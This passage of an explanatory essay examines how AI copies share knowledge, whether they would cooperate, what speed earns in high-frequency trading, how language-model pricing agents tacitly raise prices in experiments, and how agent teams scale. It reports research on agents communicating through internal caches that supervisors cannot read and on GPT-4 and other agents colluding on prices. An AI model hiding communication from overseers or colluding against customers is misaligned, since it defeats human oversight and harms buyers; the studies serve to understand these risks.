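8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 2.05 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 6,500 years. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second, which is nothing unusual inside a data centre, would move the same weights in 80 seconds. The link is about 2.6 billion times as fast as speech, so "billions" is about right for raw bits.

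The number of bits that copies of a model exchange doesn't measure how much knowledge they share. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, and a person can say it in a few seconds. If a model learned that number through an 8-bit change to each of its trillion weights, its copies would exchange about 240 billion times as many bits to share the same number.

Models also store less than their file size suggests. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which a model can reproduce only by memorising it. They estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. The table applies the speech rate to this figure and to some of Hinton's figures.

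| What the speaker has to convey | Bits | Time at 39 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at 8 bits each | 8 × 10¹² | 6,500 years |
| The most that those weights could memorise, at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 × 10¹² | 2,900 years |
| Hinton's exchange of a trillion bits | 10¹² | 810 years |
| Hinton's exchange of a billion bits | 10⁹ | 10 months |
| One sentence, by Hinton's estimate | 100 | 2.6 seconds |

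The figure of 2,900 years is the time needed to convey everything the model knows to a listener who knows nothing. A copy that receives an update already has almost all of that knowledge. It would be more useful to compare how much *new* knowledge each method conveys in an hour, but there is no agreed unit for measuring that.

Research shows that copies of a model can train together while exchanging much less data than they usually do. Ordinary training averages the copies' changes after every step, so the chips need very fast links. In a method called DiLoCo, groups of chips train separately for many steps before they merge their results. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev, Rush and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by having the groups share the weights a portion at a time, continue training during the exchange and compress the numbers they send. Models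 with billions of weights reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

So Hinton's figures greatly overstate how many bits the copies need to exchange. But the same result makes the advantage he describes easier to use, because copies in distant data centres could learn together over slower links.

### What deployed copies exchange

Hinton's mechanism operates during training, and most agents that customers use in 2026 are not training while they work. OhmyNews points out that developers do most of a model's training before releasing it. A chatbot that seems to remember a conversation is usually rereading stored text, and its weights stay the same. If one copy finds in the morning that a supplier has gone bankrupt, the others won't have that information by the afternoon unless a person or program sends it to them.

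Agents mostly send each other text. Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 30 times as fast as people speak, which is a large advantage but far less than a billionfold one.

Models also read much faster than they write, because they can process all the words of a message at the same time. If one agent sends a long report to a thousand others, they can all read it within moments. A person can send a report to a thousand colleagues just as quickly, but the colleagues take much longer to read it.

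Some researchers are trying to let models communicate without text. As a language model reads, it stores a large set of intermediate numbers for each token, called the key-value cache, and uses them when it writes. Fu, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to translate one model's cache into a form another model could use. The receiving model answered about twice as fast as when the two models communicated in text, and its answers were about 3 to 5% more accurate.

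Copies of the same model can pass their internal states to one another without a translator. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Yang, Qiu and colleagues had agents do this with no extra training. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6% across nine benchmarks, and the systems ran about four times as fast while generating over 70% fewer tokens.

The gains in these experiments are useful but small relative to the extra data. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache takes about 2.6 million bits per token, while 17 bits are enough to identify the token. A copy that sends its cache therefore transmits about 150,000 times as much data as one that sends only the text, but the receiver could have worked out much of that information from the text.

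Direct exchange could still make AI systems harder to control. A supervisor can read messages between agents and may notice a plan to deceive somebody, but nobody can read a cache that way.

### Would copies want the same things?

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects superintelligent systems to form larger and more effective groups than people can. The members of such groups would need to share aims as well as knowledge. Hinton suggests that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to wars and religion than people because they are immortal and didn't evolve, but he gives no evidence for this in his abstract.

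Carl Shulman gave a more detailed argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) about emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An owner could train one emulation, save it at its best, run a thousand copies for a day, and then delete them and start again from the saved version. This would be very productive if the copies accepted deletion, but copies that fought to survive would be expensive to run and guard.

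Shulman argues that competition would therefore favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Worker ants make similar sacrifices for their colony, even though they are less closely related than copies would be. Shulman thinks such groups could be dangerous because they are capable and internally united, but could also help solve global coordination problems.

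His argument is about what competition would select over time, so we can't infer from it what the first copies would want. It also applies imperfectly to language models. An emulation would inherit a human fear of death, which selection would have to overcome. AI companies already start and stop copies of their models all day, and this doesn't require the copies to be loyal to one another.

Another argument for cooperation does not depend on selection. Suppose two copies of a model play the prisoner's dilemma once, in separate rooms. Each tries only to maximize its own score and must cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the copy's score and the second is its twin's.

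| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Copy defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An exact copy facing an identical situation should cooperate with its twin, although the usual advice is to defect. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. But the copy can expect its twin to reason as it does and reach the same decision, in which case they earn 3 points each by cooperating or 1 point each by defecting.

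The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the twin makes the same choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is, cooperating earns 3*p* points on average, while defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which means *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory favours cooperation here because it recommends the act that gives the strongest evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, so on this view both should defect, and each would get 1 point.

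Real copies also differ from the ideal twin. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, and according to OhmyNews, even identical weights can give slightly different results on different hardware. If a model cooperates in nine cases out of ten because of random draws made separately in each room, a copy that knows this learns nothing about its twin from its own choice, because the twin will cooperate nine times out of ten either way.

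Copies diverge further as they receive different instructions and have different experiences. Two copies may start the day identical, but a few hours later one may have read a company's confidential accounts while the other has dealt with an angry customer. When their users want incompatible things, such as opposite outcomes in a lawsuit, neither copy can rely on the other to make the same choice.

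The content of the goal matters as well. If two copies both want a disease cured, neither cares which one finds the cure. If each instead wants a high score for *itself*, copying the goal makes them rivals. The twin argument can still help them when cooperation leaves both better off, as in the game above, but it can't help them divide a fixed prize.

Copies of a model often need to differ to work together usefully. Two identical programmers who always made the same decision would both fix the same bug. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe agents that create copies of themselves, give them different subtasks and combine the results. The three authors regard disagreement between such copies as a resource. Hinton similarly said on StarTalk that AI diagnoses illness better when several copies take on different roles and talk to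 each other. But the more the roles differ, the less one copy can infer about another from its own decisions.

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that current models favour their copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated public goods game. Players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally, so each is tempted to let the others contribute. Telling models that they were playing against themselves, rather than against another AI agent, significantly changed how much they cooperated. But they cooperated more in some settings and less in others, whereas models that reliably treated their copies as allies would have cooperated more in all of them.

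*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama and colleagues, 2024) looked at models' reasoning instead. In these problems, someone else's behaviour depends on a prediction or copy of one's own decision, as in the twin game. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers also tended to favour evidential decision theory more. If that trend continues, more capable models may be more willing to cooperate with their copies, at least when they recognise them as copies. But the study measured answers to written questions, and a model that endorses cooperation in its answers may still defect when a user has told it to win.

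## High-speed trading and what a lead in reaction time earns

The copies in Karnofsky's scenario start by earning money, some of them as traders. Financial markets are a good place to study how much traders can earn from speed alone, because trading programs have long reacted faster than any person can, and exchanges record when each order arrives.

### How a stale price becomes money

A market maker is a trader who offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and profits from the difference. Suppose a market maker in London is offering to sell 1,000 shares in a company at £10.00 each when their price on another exchange jumps to £10.03. The London offer is now stale, and whoever buys the shares at £10.00 and sells them at £10.03 makes £30 at the market maker's expense.

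The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other traders send messages to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, that buyer makes £30, and a rival whose message arrives ten millionths of a second later makes nothing.

Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a system responds. It requires no secret information or forecasting skill, since everyone in the race has seen the same price change. Even if all the traders had identical equipment, the exchange would still process one message first, and its sender would take the whole profit. Trading firms have therefore paid for microwave links between cities and for space beside the exchanges' computers. People can't compete in these races because they need about a fifth of a second just to react to a signal.

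### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured the races directly. Ordinary market data leave out orders that fail, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers. The researchers obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in total. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price within a window of at most 500 microseconds (millionths of a second), and at least one succeeded and one failed.

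The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come that close together. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. Together, the races in one share took up 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour day but contained about a fifth of that day's trading.

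Six firms won 82% of the races. One of the same six was also the first loser in about 85% of them, so they were mostly racing one another. Much of their income came from slower participants, who made 58% of the offers that racers took but won only about 20% of the races.

The average race was worth about £2, and roughly one in five races had lost the winner money a second later. But there were some 71,000 races a day across the index, worth about £132,000 in total on this one exchange. Aquilina and colleagues used the close relationship between race profits and trading volume to estimate annual race profits at £60 million for the United Kingdom and about $5 billion for the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the global figure. That global estimate is based on nine weeks of data from one country. It also leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, so the total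 for all markets must be higher.

Five billion dollars would not finance a takeover, though it is a lot for a few firms to share. It would pay for about 160,000 of the 317 million copies Karnofsky imagined, at the $32,000 a year each would cost at 2021 prices. Adding copies wouldn't increase the sum, because a newcomer with a faster program would win races that someone else used to win, and a thousand copies of the fastest program would chase the same stale offers. A bigger lead doesn't make a single race worth more either. In the example above, the prize is £30 whether the winner is ahead by ten microseconds or a tenth of a second. Traders also spend part of their winnings on staying ahead.

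Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost to everyone else at about £42 for every £1 million traded, which is too little for ordinary savers to worry about but matters to large investors. The $5 billion figure covers only what speed earns when being first is the only skill involved, so it leaves out other income that fast firms earn from speed, such as from market making.

### The Flash Crash

Fast programs can also move a whole market without anyone intending it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened.

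Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. To protect itself against a fall in prices, a fund began at 2:32 p.m. to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. It used a program set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.

That rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, the firms with the fastest programs, were buying contracts and selling them to one another almost immediately. If this doubled the volume, the fund's program would sell twice as fast, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared. In the last 15 seconds before trading stopped, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

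According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Long-term sellers together had sold about 80,000, while long-term buyers had bought only 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange that runs the E-Mini market paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to rise.

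The pause probably helped. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery can't have come from the main seller stopping. But this was a single event with no comparison, and bargain hunters might have arrived at those prices anyway. The pause covered only E-Mini contracts. At about the same time, buyers and sellers disappeared from the markets for many individual shares, some of which sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These were placeholder prices that market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote something.

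*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) compares E-Mini trades on the day of the crash with those of the previous three days. It concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the available offers ahead of slower participants. A later version reports that the most active of these firms didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Apparently their programs were trading as usual, which became dangerous only in combination with one very large order.

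The regulators found no market manipulation. Drum (2010), writing for *Mother Jones*, was not reassured, because authorities can at least try to monitor manipulation, whereas a large order from a worried investor is legal. The finding also matters for AI, because the fast programs produced a collective effect that none of their owners wanted, with no shared goal and very little intelligence.

### Delays that remove a lead

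The pause in Chicago came from a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. Exchanges can also use speed bumps and batch auctions, which work all the time instead of only in a crisis. All three restore a serial bottleneck that faster machines had removed.

The five-second pause in Chicago is at least half a million times as long as the usual winning margin in the London races. It is long enough for programs to reset and for people to enter or cancel an order, but hardly long enough for anyone to work out what is going on. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. The SEC and the exchanges also introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which the Chicago pause had not protected.

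A speed bump delays incoming orders by a tiny, fixed time. Delaying every message equally would not change their sequence, so the exchange has to exempt some, usually cancellations. Suppose it delays orders to buy by one millisecond. The market maker with the stale £10.00 offer now has an extra millisecond to withdraw it, and no longer has to be among the fastest firms in the world to avoid losing £30.

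In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries them all out at one price. Several traders who want the stale offer must outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.03 and leaves most of the gain with the seller. A lead of ten microseconds helps only if the news breaks in the last ten microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 10,000.

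Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a design of this kind would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. Investors pay a little over 0.03% of the amount traded, and latency arbitrage accounts for about 0.0053%, or roughly a sixth of that cost. The researchers calculated this from a model and did not test it by running such an auction. They add that regulators worldwide have not agreed on what to do, and that the firms earning these profits have good reason to defend the present system.

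A delay removes an advantage only by lasting longer than the lead. An AI that does a day's analysis in an hour would still be almost 23 hours ahead after a five-second pause. Exchanges can slow everyone down at once because every order passes through their computers, but few other activities have a central point like this.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

In the London races, competition between fast programs limits what each can earn. Programs that set prices in shops could earn more by competing less. Most competition laws forbid cartels, in which the managers of rival firms agree to keep prices high. But firms can sometimes keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects rivals to respond to a price cut with their own.

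In an experiment from Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price, at which no firm can gain by changing its own price alone, is 1.33. The monopoly price, which a single owner of all four firms would choose to maximise their combined profit, is 2.05.

| | Profit of Firm A per round | Profit of each rival per round |
|---|---|---|
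| All four charge 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Firm A cuts to 1.50, the others stay at 2.05 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| All four charge 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Firm A gains 0.14 in the round when it undercuts. If the others then drop to the competitive price for two rounds, Firm A earns 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.50 over the three rounds, compared with 0.60 if it had left its price alone.

The gain from a price cut lasts only until rivals react. A shop that cuts its prices can get a week of extra sales if its competitors check prices weekly, but may get only minutes if they use software. Faster reactions can therefore make high prices easier to maintain. Lee cites research by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when some adopted faster pricing technology than others.

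The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stations don't announce when they adopt the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because a station might adopt the software in response to changing profits, they used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

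Margins, the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel, did not rise at stations without local competitors, which counts against the idea that the software simply sets better prices. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. In Assad's earlier working paper, adoption raised margins by 9% on average where stations had competitors, and by 28% where both stations in a two-station market had adopted. The published figures may differ. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise would cost drivers another 2.8 cents a litre.

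We would expect this pattern if the programs were learning not to undercut each other. It doesn't show how they did so, and the researchers inferred adoption rather than observing it. Still, the result comes from real customers paying real prices, unlike the results of experiments with newer AI systems so far.

### Language models as price setters

Older pricing algorithms learn by trial and error, which can take a very long time. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that some common learning algorithms needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle on a price in a simulated market. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take over 11 years to get through 100,000 rounds. Language models learn something about business during training, so they can start setting prices at once.

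In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or say that the rival was an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices. In 42 runs of 300 rounds each, they generally settled on prices above the competitive level.

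Small changes to the wording of the instructions had a large effect on pricing. In half of the runs, the instructions stressed profit again, and the agents earned close to the monopoly profit. In the other half, the instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, and the agents set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The agents could already state this when asked, so mentioning it seems to have changed which considerations guided their pricing.

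Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In later tests the main results held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

These experiments used two sellers, usually with the same model and instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied both the number of sellers and how alike they were, mostly with the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while "impatient" ones pursued immediate profit.

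| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older learning algorithm | 2 to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
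| Five patient agents | 3% |

The result for three agents seems odd because economists expect prices to fall as sellers are added. One possible reason is that prices have more room to rise when there are more sellers. In Lee's market, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. With five sellers, however, the agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment could barely keep prices up.

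Lee's results suggest that this limit depends on the model. He ran four-seller markets for 200 rounds with cheap models from four companies and measured what share of a monopoly's extra profit the sellers captured. Four Claude agents captured 79%, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

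Lee's experiment also bears on whether copies of one model are especially good at coordinating. On average, markets with mixed models captured about as much extra profit as markets where every seller used the same one, although markets containing all four models captured less. Identical weights therefore don't seem necessary for this kind of coordination. Which models took part mattered more, and Gemini tended to raise prices.

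Although Gemini led prices up, it ranked third in profit in mixed markets, behind DeepSeek and Claude and ahead of GPT. Its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers, and once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. An agent that leads a group to higher prices may therefore gain less from them than the agents that follow.

How a firm sets up its pricing agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues studied sellers of identical products, where competition is harshest because customers always choose the cheapest. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every round could still keep prices high. Prices fell almost to cost when the competing agents saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 rounds. In separate tests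 that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects.

One run shows how little communication an agent needs. The agent competed against a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price exactly, so the two split the customers. The program counted this as a sale and raised its price again. By round 21, both were charging the maximum.

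Bichler and colleagues also found that, over 2,000 rounds, agents that updated every 25 rounds earned 71 to 72% of the profit against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. But this lead depended on the opponents learning slowly. An algorithm that used its rival's visible prices to work out what every other price would have earned made 71% of the profit against the agent that chose a new price every round.

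These results may not apply to real shops. The simulated markets have a few sellers with one product each and stable demand, while a real shop faces new competitors, changing costs and customers who remember being overcharged. Keppo and colleagues note that the models' training data include textbook accounts of how competing firms behave, so an agent may recognise the experiment and act as those accounts describe. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, which a large firm might not do.

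Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have already adopted AI pricing tools of this kind, but Keppo and colleagues consider these uses too recent to provide much public data. The German study therefore remains the strongest evidence of an effect on real customers, though it examined software that was in use before language models could set prices.

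If the effect appears, competition authorities will have difficulty addressing it because their laws generally require proof of an agreement. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The experiments suggest measures such as restricting access to rivals' prices and checking how firms set up their agents as well as the instructions they give them. The extra profit would go to the firms, not to their agents, and customers could still avoid the higher prices wherever a new seller was willing to charge less.

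## Teams of up to 10,000 AI agents and what adding agents achieves

Agents that work for one developer don't need to compete, so they can divide up a problem and share what they find. In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents do this on a famous problem in mathematics. They apparently solved it within four days, but it is much less clear how many of the agents were needed.

### The Navier–Stokes run

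The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, despite viscosity, which tends to smooth out its motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

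OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, then shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. The official problem statement allows such a force.

OpenAI began the work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone else had solved two of the prize problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open problems, using an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flow always lasts, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

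Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

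People did some of the coordinating. Besides choosing the problems and moving the agents, they encouraged different groups to try different approaches. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had this help. Partway through, they switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output for this problem. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second and sent about three messages an hour. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so they did most of their work alone. A single agent writing at the same rate would need about 100 years to produce as much text.

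OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites a higher estimate, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, of about $22 million for Navier–Stokes alone. Both estimates use retail prices, but OpenAI used an internal model that has no retail price.

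The result is probably correct, but the check covers only the code, not the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. The code often places stricter conditions than the paper on how quickly certain quantities can change, so the written argument could be wrong even if the code runs successfully. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The models' run took less than four days, and two months later mathematicians were still trying to follow the written proof.

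A later claim concerns a fluid with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted it on 20 November. Nobody outside their team has yet reported confirming it, and confirmation would not settle whether OpenAI's proof is correct.

Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent AI at OpenAI, gives most of the credit to the model rather than the size of the team. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried it with fewer because such runs are expensive.

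Credit is hard to divide by percentage when a result depends on both the strength of the model and the number of agents. A weaker model might never have found the proof, however many agents were used. One copy of the strong model might have found it eventually, though surely not by that Saturday. Brown knows these systems well, but his 10% is a judgement, since there was no comparison to measure it with.

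### How output grows with the number of agents

Adding people to a project usually gets it done sooner but takes more hours of work in total. Economists describe this with the exponent λ. If one worker produces one unit of output a day, *N* workers together produce

*N* to the power λ

units a day. When λ is 1, ten workers do ten times as much as one. When λ is 0, the other nine add nothing. In between, workers duplicate one another's efforts, wait for one another and spend time explaining what they have done, which is why economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter.

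Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI. He considers this very similar to what economists find for human teams. The table shows what his range implies, with one agent's output and cost per unit both set to 1.

| Agents | Output at λ = 0.5 | Output at λ = 0.7 | Cost per unit of output |
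|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 2 to 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 4 to 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 8 to 32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 16 to 100 |

If the same range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, one agent would have needed 100 to 631 times 88 hours, or about one to six years. This is much less than the 100 years one agent would take to write all the text, because a large team writes a lot that a lone agent wouldn't need to. But the estimate assumes that a lone agent could keep making progress for years, which nobody has shown.

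On a single project, Karnofsky's 317 million copies would achieve only about 18,000 to 890,000 times as much as one copy. His comparison with humanity still largely holds, since 317 million people on one project would lose about as much of their potential output, and copies doing separate jobs would lose none. Because of the exponent, added speed increases a project's output more than added copies do. A copy that runs ten times faster does ten times as much work, while ten copies on one project do only 3.2 to 5 times as much. A million of Amodei's copies at 100 times human speed would therefore accomplish 4 to 10 times as much on one project as 100 million copies at human speed.

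λ could also rise. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had trained alone, and that messages from other agents broke their concentration. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and rewards them for reaching objectives together, which may help explain why its agents later coordinated without instructions to do so.

### Larger teams mostly finish sooner

Anthropic tested agent teams of different sizes for Claude Opus 5.5's system card, the document that describes the model's capabilities and risks. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came from going from 1 agent to 10. Going from 10 to 100 mainly saved time. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer.

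The same pattern appeared when agents had to control groups of robot arms. *RoboTeam* (2026) compared a single agent with three kinds of team, all running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and allowed up to 24 hours per task. Each system eventually completed 27 to 29 tasks, but after six hours the teams had completed 22 or 23 and the single agent only 14. On tasks that both completed, the teams were typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent. A team with a hierarchy was 1.3 times as fast as one that adapted its structure to the task, but used 1.9 times as many tokens.

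Teams of agents take time to get started. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained models to run organisations in which a "CEO" agent hires others, and tested them on 49 research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours. A single agent reached half of its final score in 18 minutes, while the organisations took 20 to 23 minutes because they had to hire and plan first. The best organisation overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes but finished only slightly ahead. An organisation with eight hires finished just below the single agent.

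Adding agents can improve results without saving time. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers wrote better programs than one agent, but took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead agent had to wait for its workers. In a smaller comparison in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team reached slightly better solutions than a single agent over 20 runs, with almost the same median search time.

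How well the lead agent divides the work may matter more than how many agents it has. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as "orchestrators", which split up a task, create subagents and combine their results but can't do any of the work themselves. The models were given 400 problems of eight types, such as downloading batches of files, diagnosing computer failures and writing long surveys. Kimi-k2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number, because more of its subagents did useful work in parallel instead of waiting or repeating one another's work.

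All ten orchestrators could choose from the same pool of subagents, yet their average scores ranged from 25 to 50 out of 100. The best model in that pool scored 24 when it worked alone, so the team under the weakest orchestrator did barely better than that one model. The orchestrators generally did worst at combining the subagents' results into one coherent answer, a job that grows as more subagents are added.

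### Ten teams of ten against one team of 100

A developer with 100 agents could have them work separately, in one team or in several small teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements on 12 tasks, including designing structures, speeding up code for graphics chips and attacking a web browser. Each agent ran on the small open model Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

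Wang and colleagues ran a single team of 100 agents on four of the tasks, and ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8 to 30%. On each of these tasks, the single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64. On two of them, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Over all 12 tasks, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 separate agents. The gain was largest on a task that required writing a difficult mathematical proof in a form a computer could check, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

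A simple formula explains why small teams do well. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *n* independent attempts will on average score

μ + σ × *a*ₙ,

where *a*ₙ depends only on the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On a task that involves classifying the points of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula therefore predicts:

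- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

That gives the teams an advantage of 13%, compared with a measured advantage of 17%. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it would need to average 92 to match them. The formula is less accurate on tasks where scores are far from a bell curve, and it wrongly predicted which arrangement would do better on three of the 12 tasks.

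The big team made poor use of its many agents partly because large groups tend to settle on one approach and stop exploring others. Separate teams can't all follow the same bad idea. OpenAI also kept its groups apart for a while before passing ideas between them, though its successful group was a thousand times the size of these teams.

Adding agents improved performance as well as speed. On the network task, giving a lone agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for 6 hours, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. A likely reason, according to *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), is that the text an agent accumulates over a long session can make it perform worse. A team divides that text among its agents, so part of the apparent benefit of teamwork may come from avoiding this problem. Agents with better memory would therefore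 benefit less from working in teams.

### Why some experiments find no gain from teamwork

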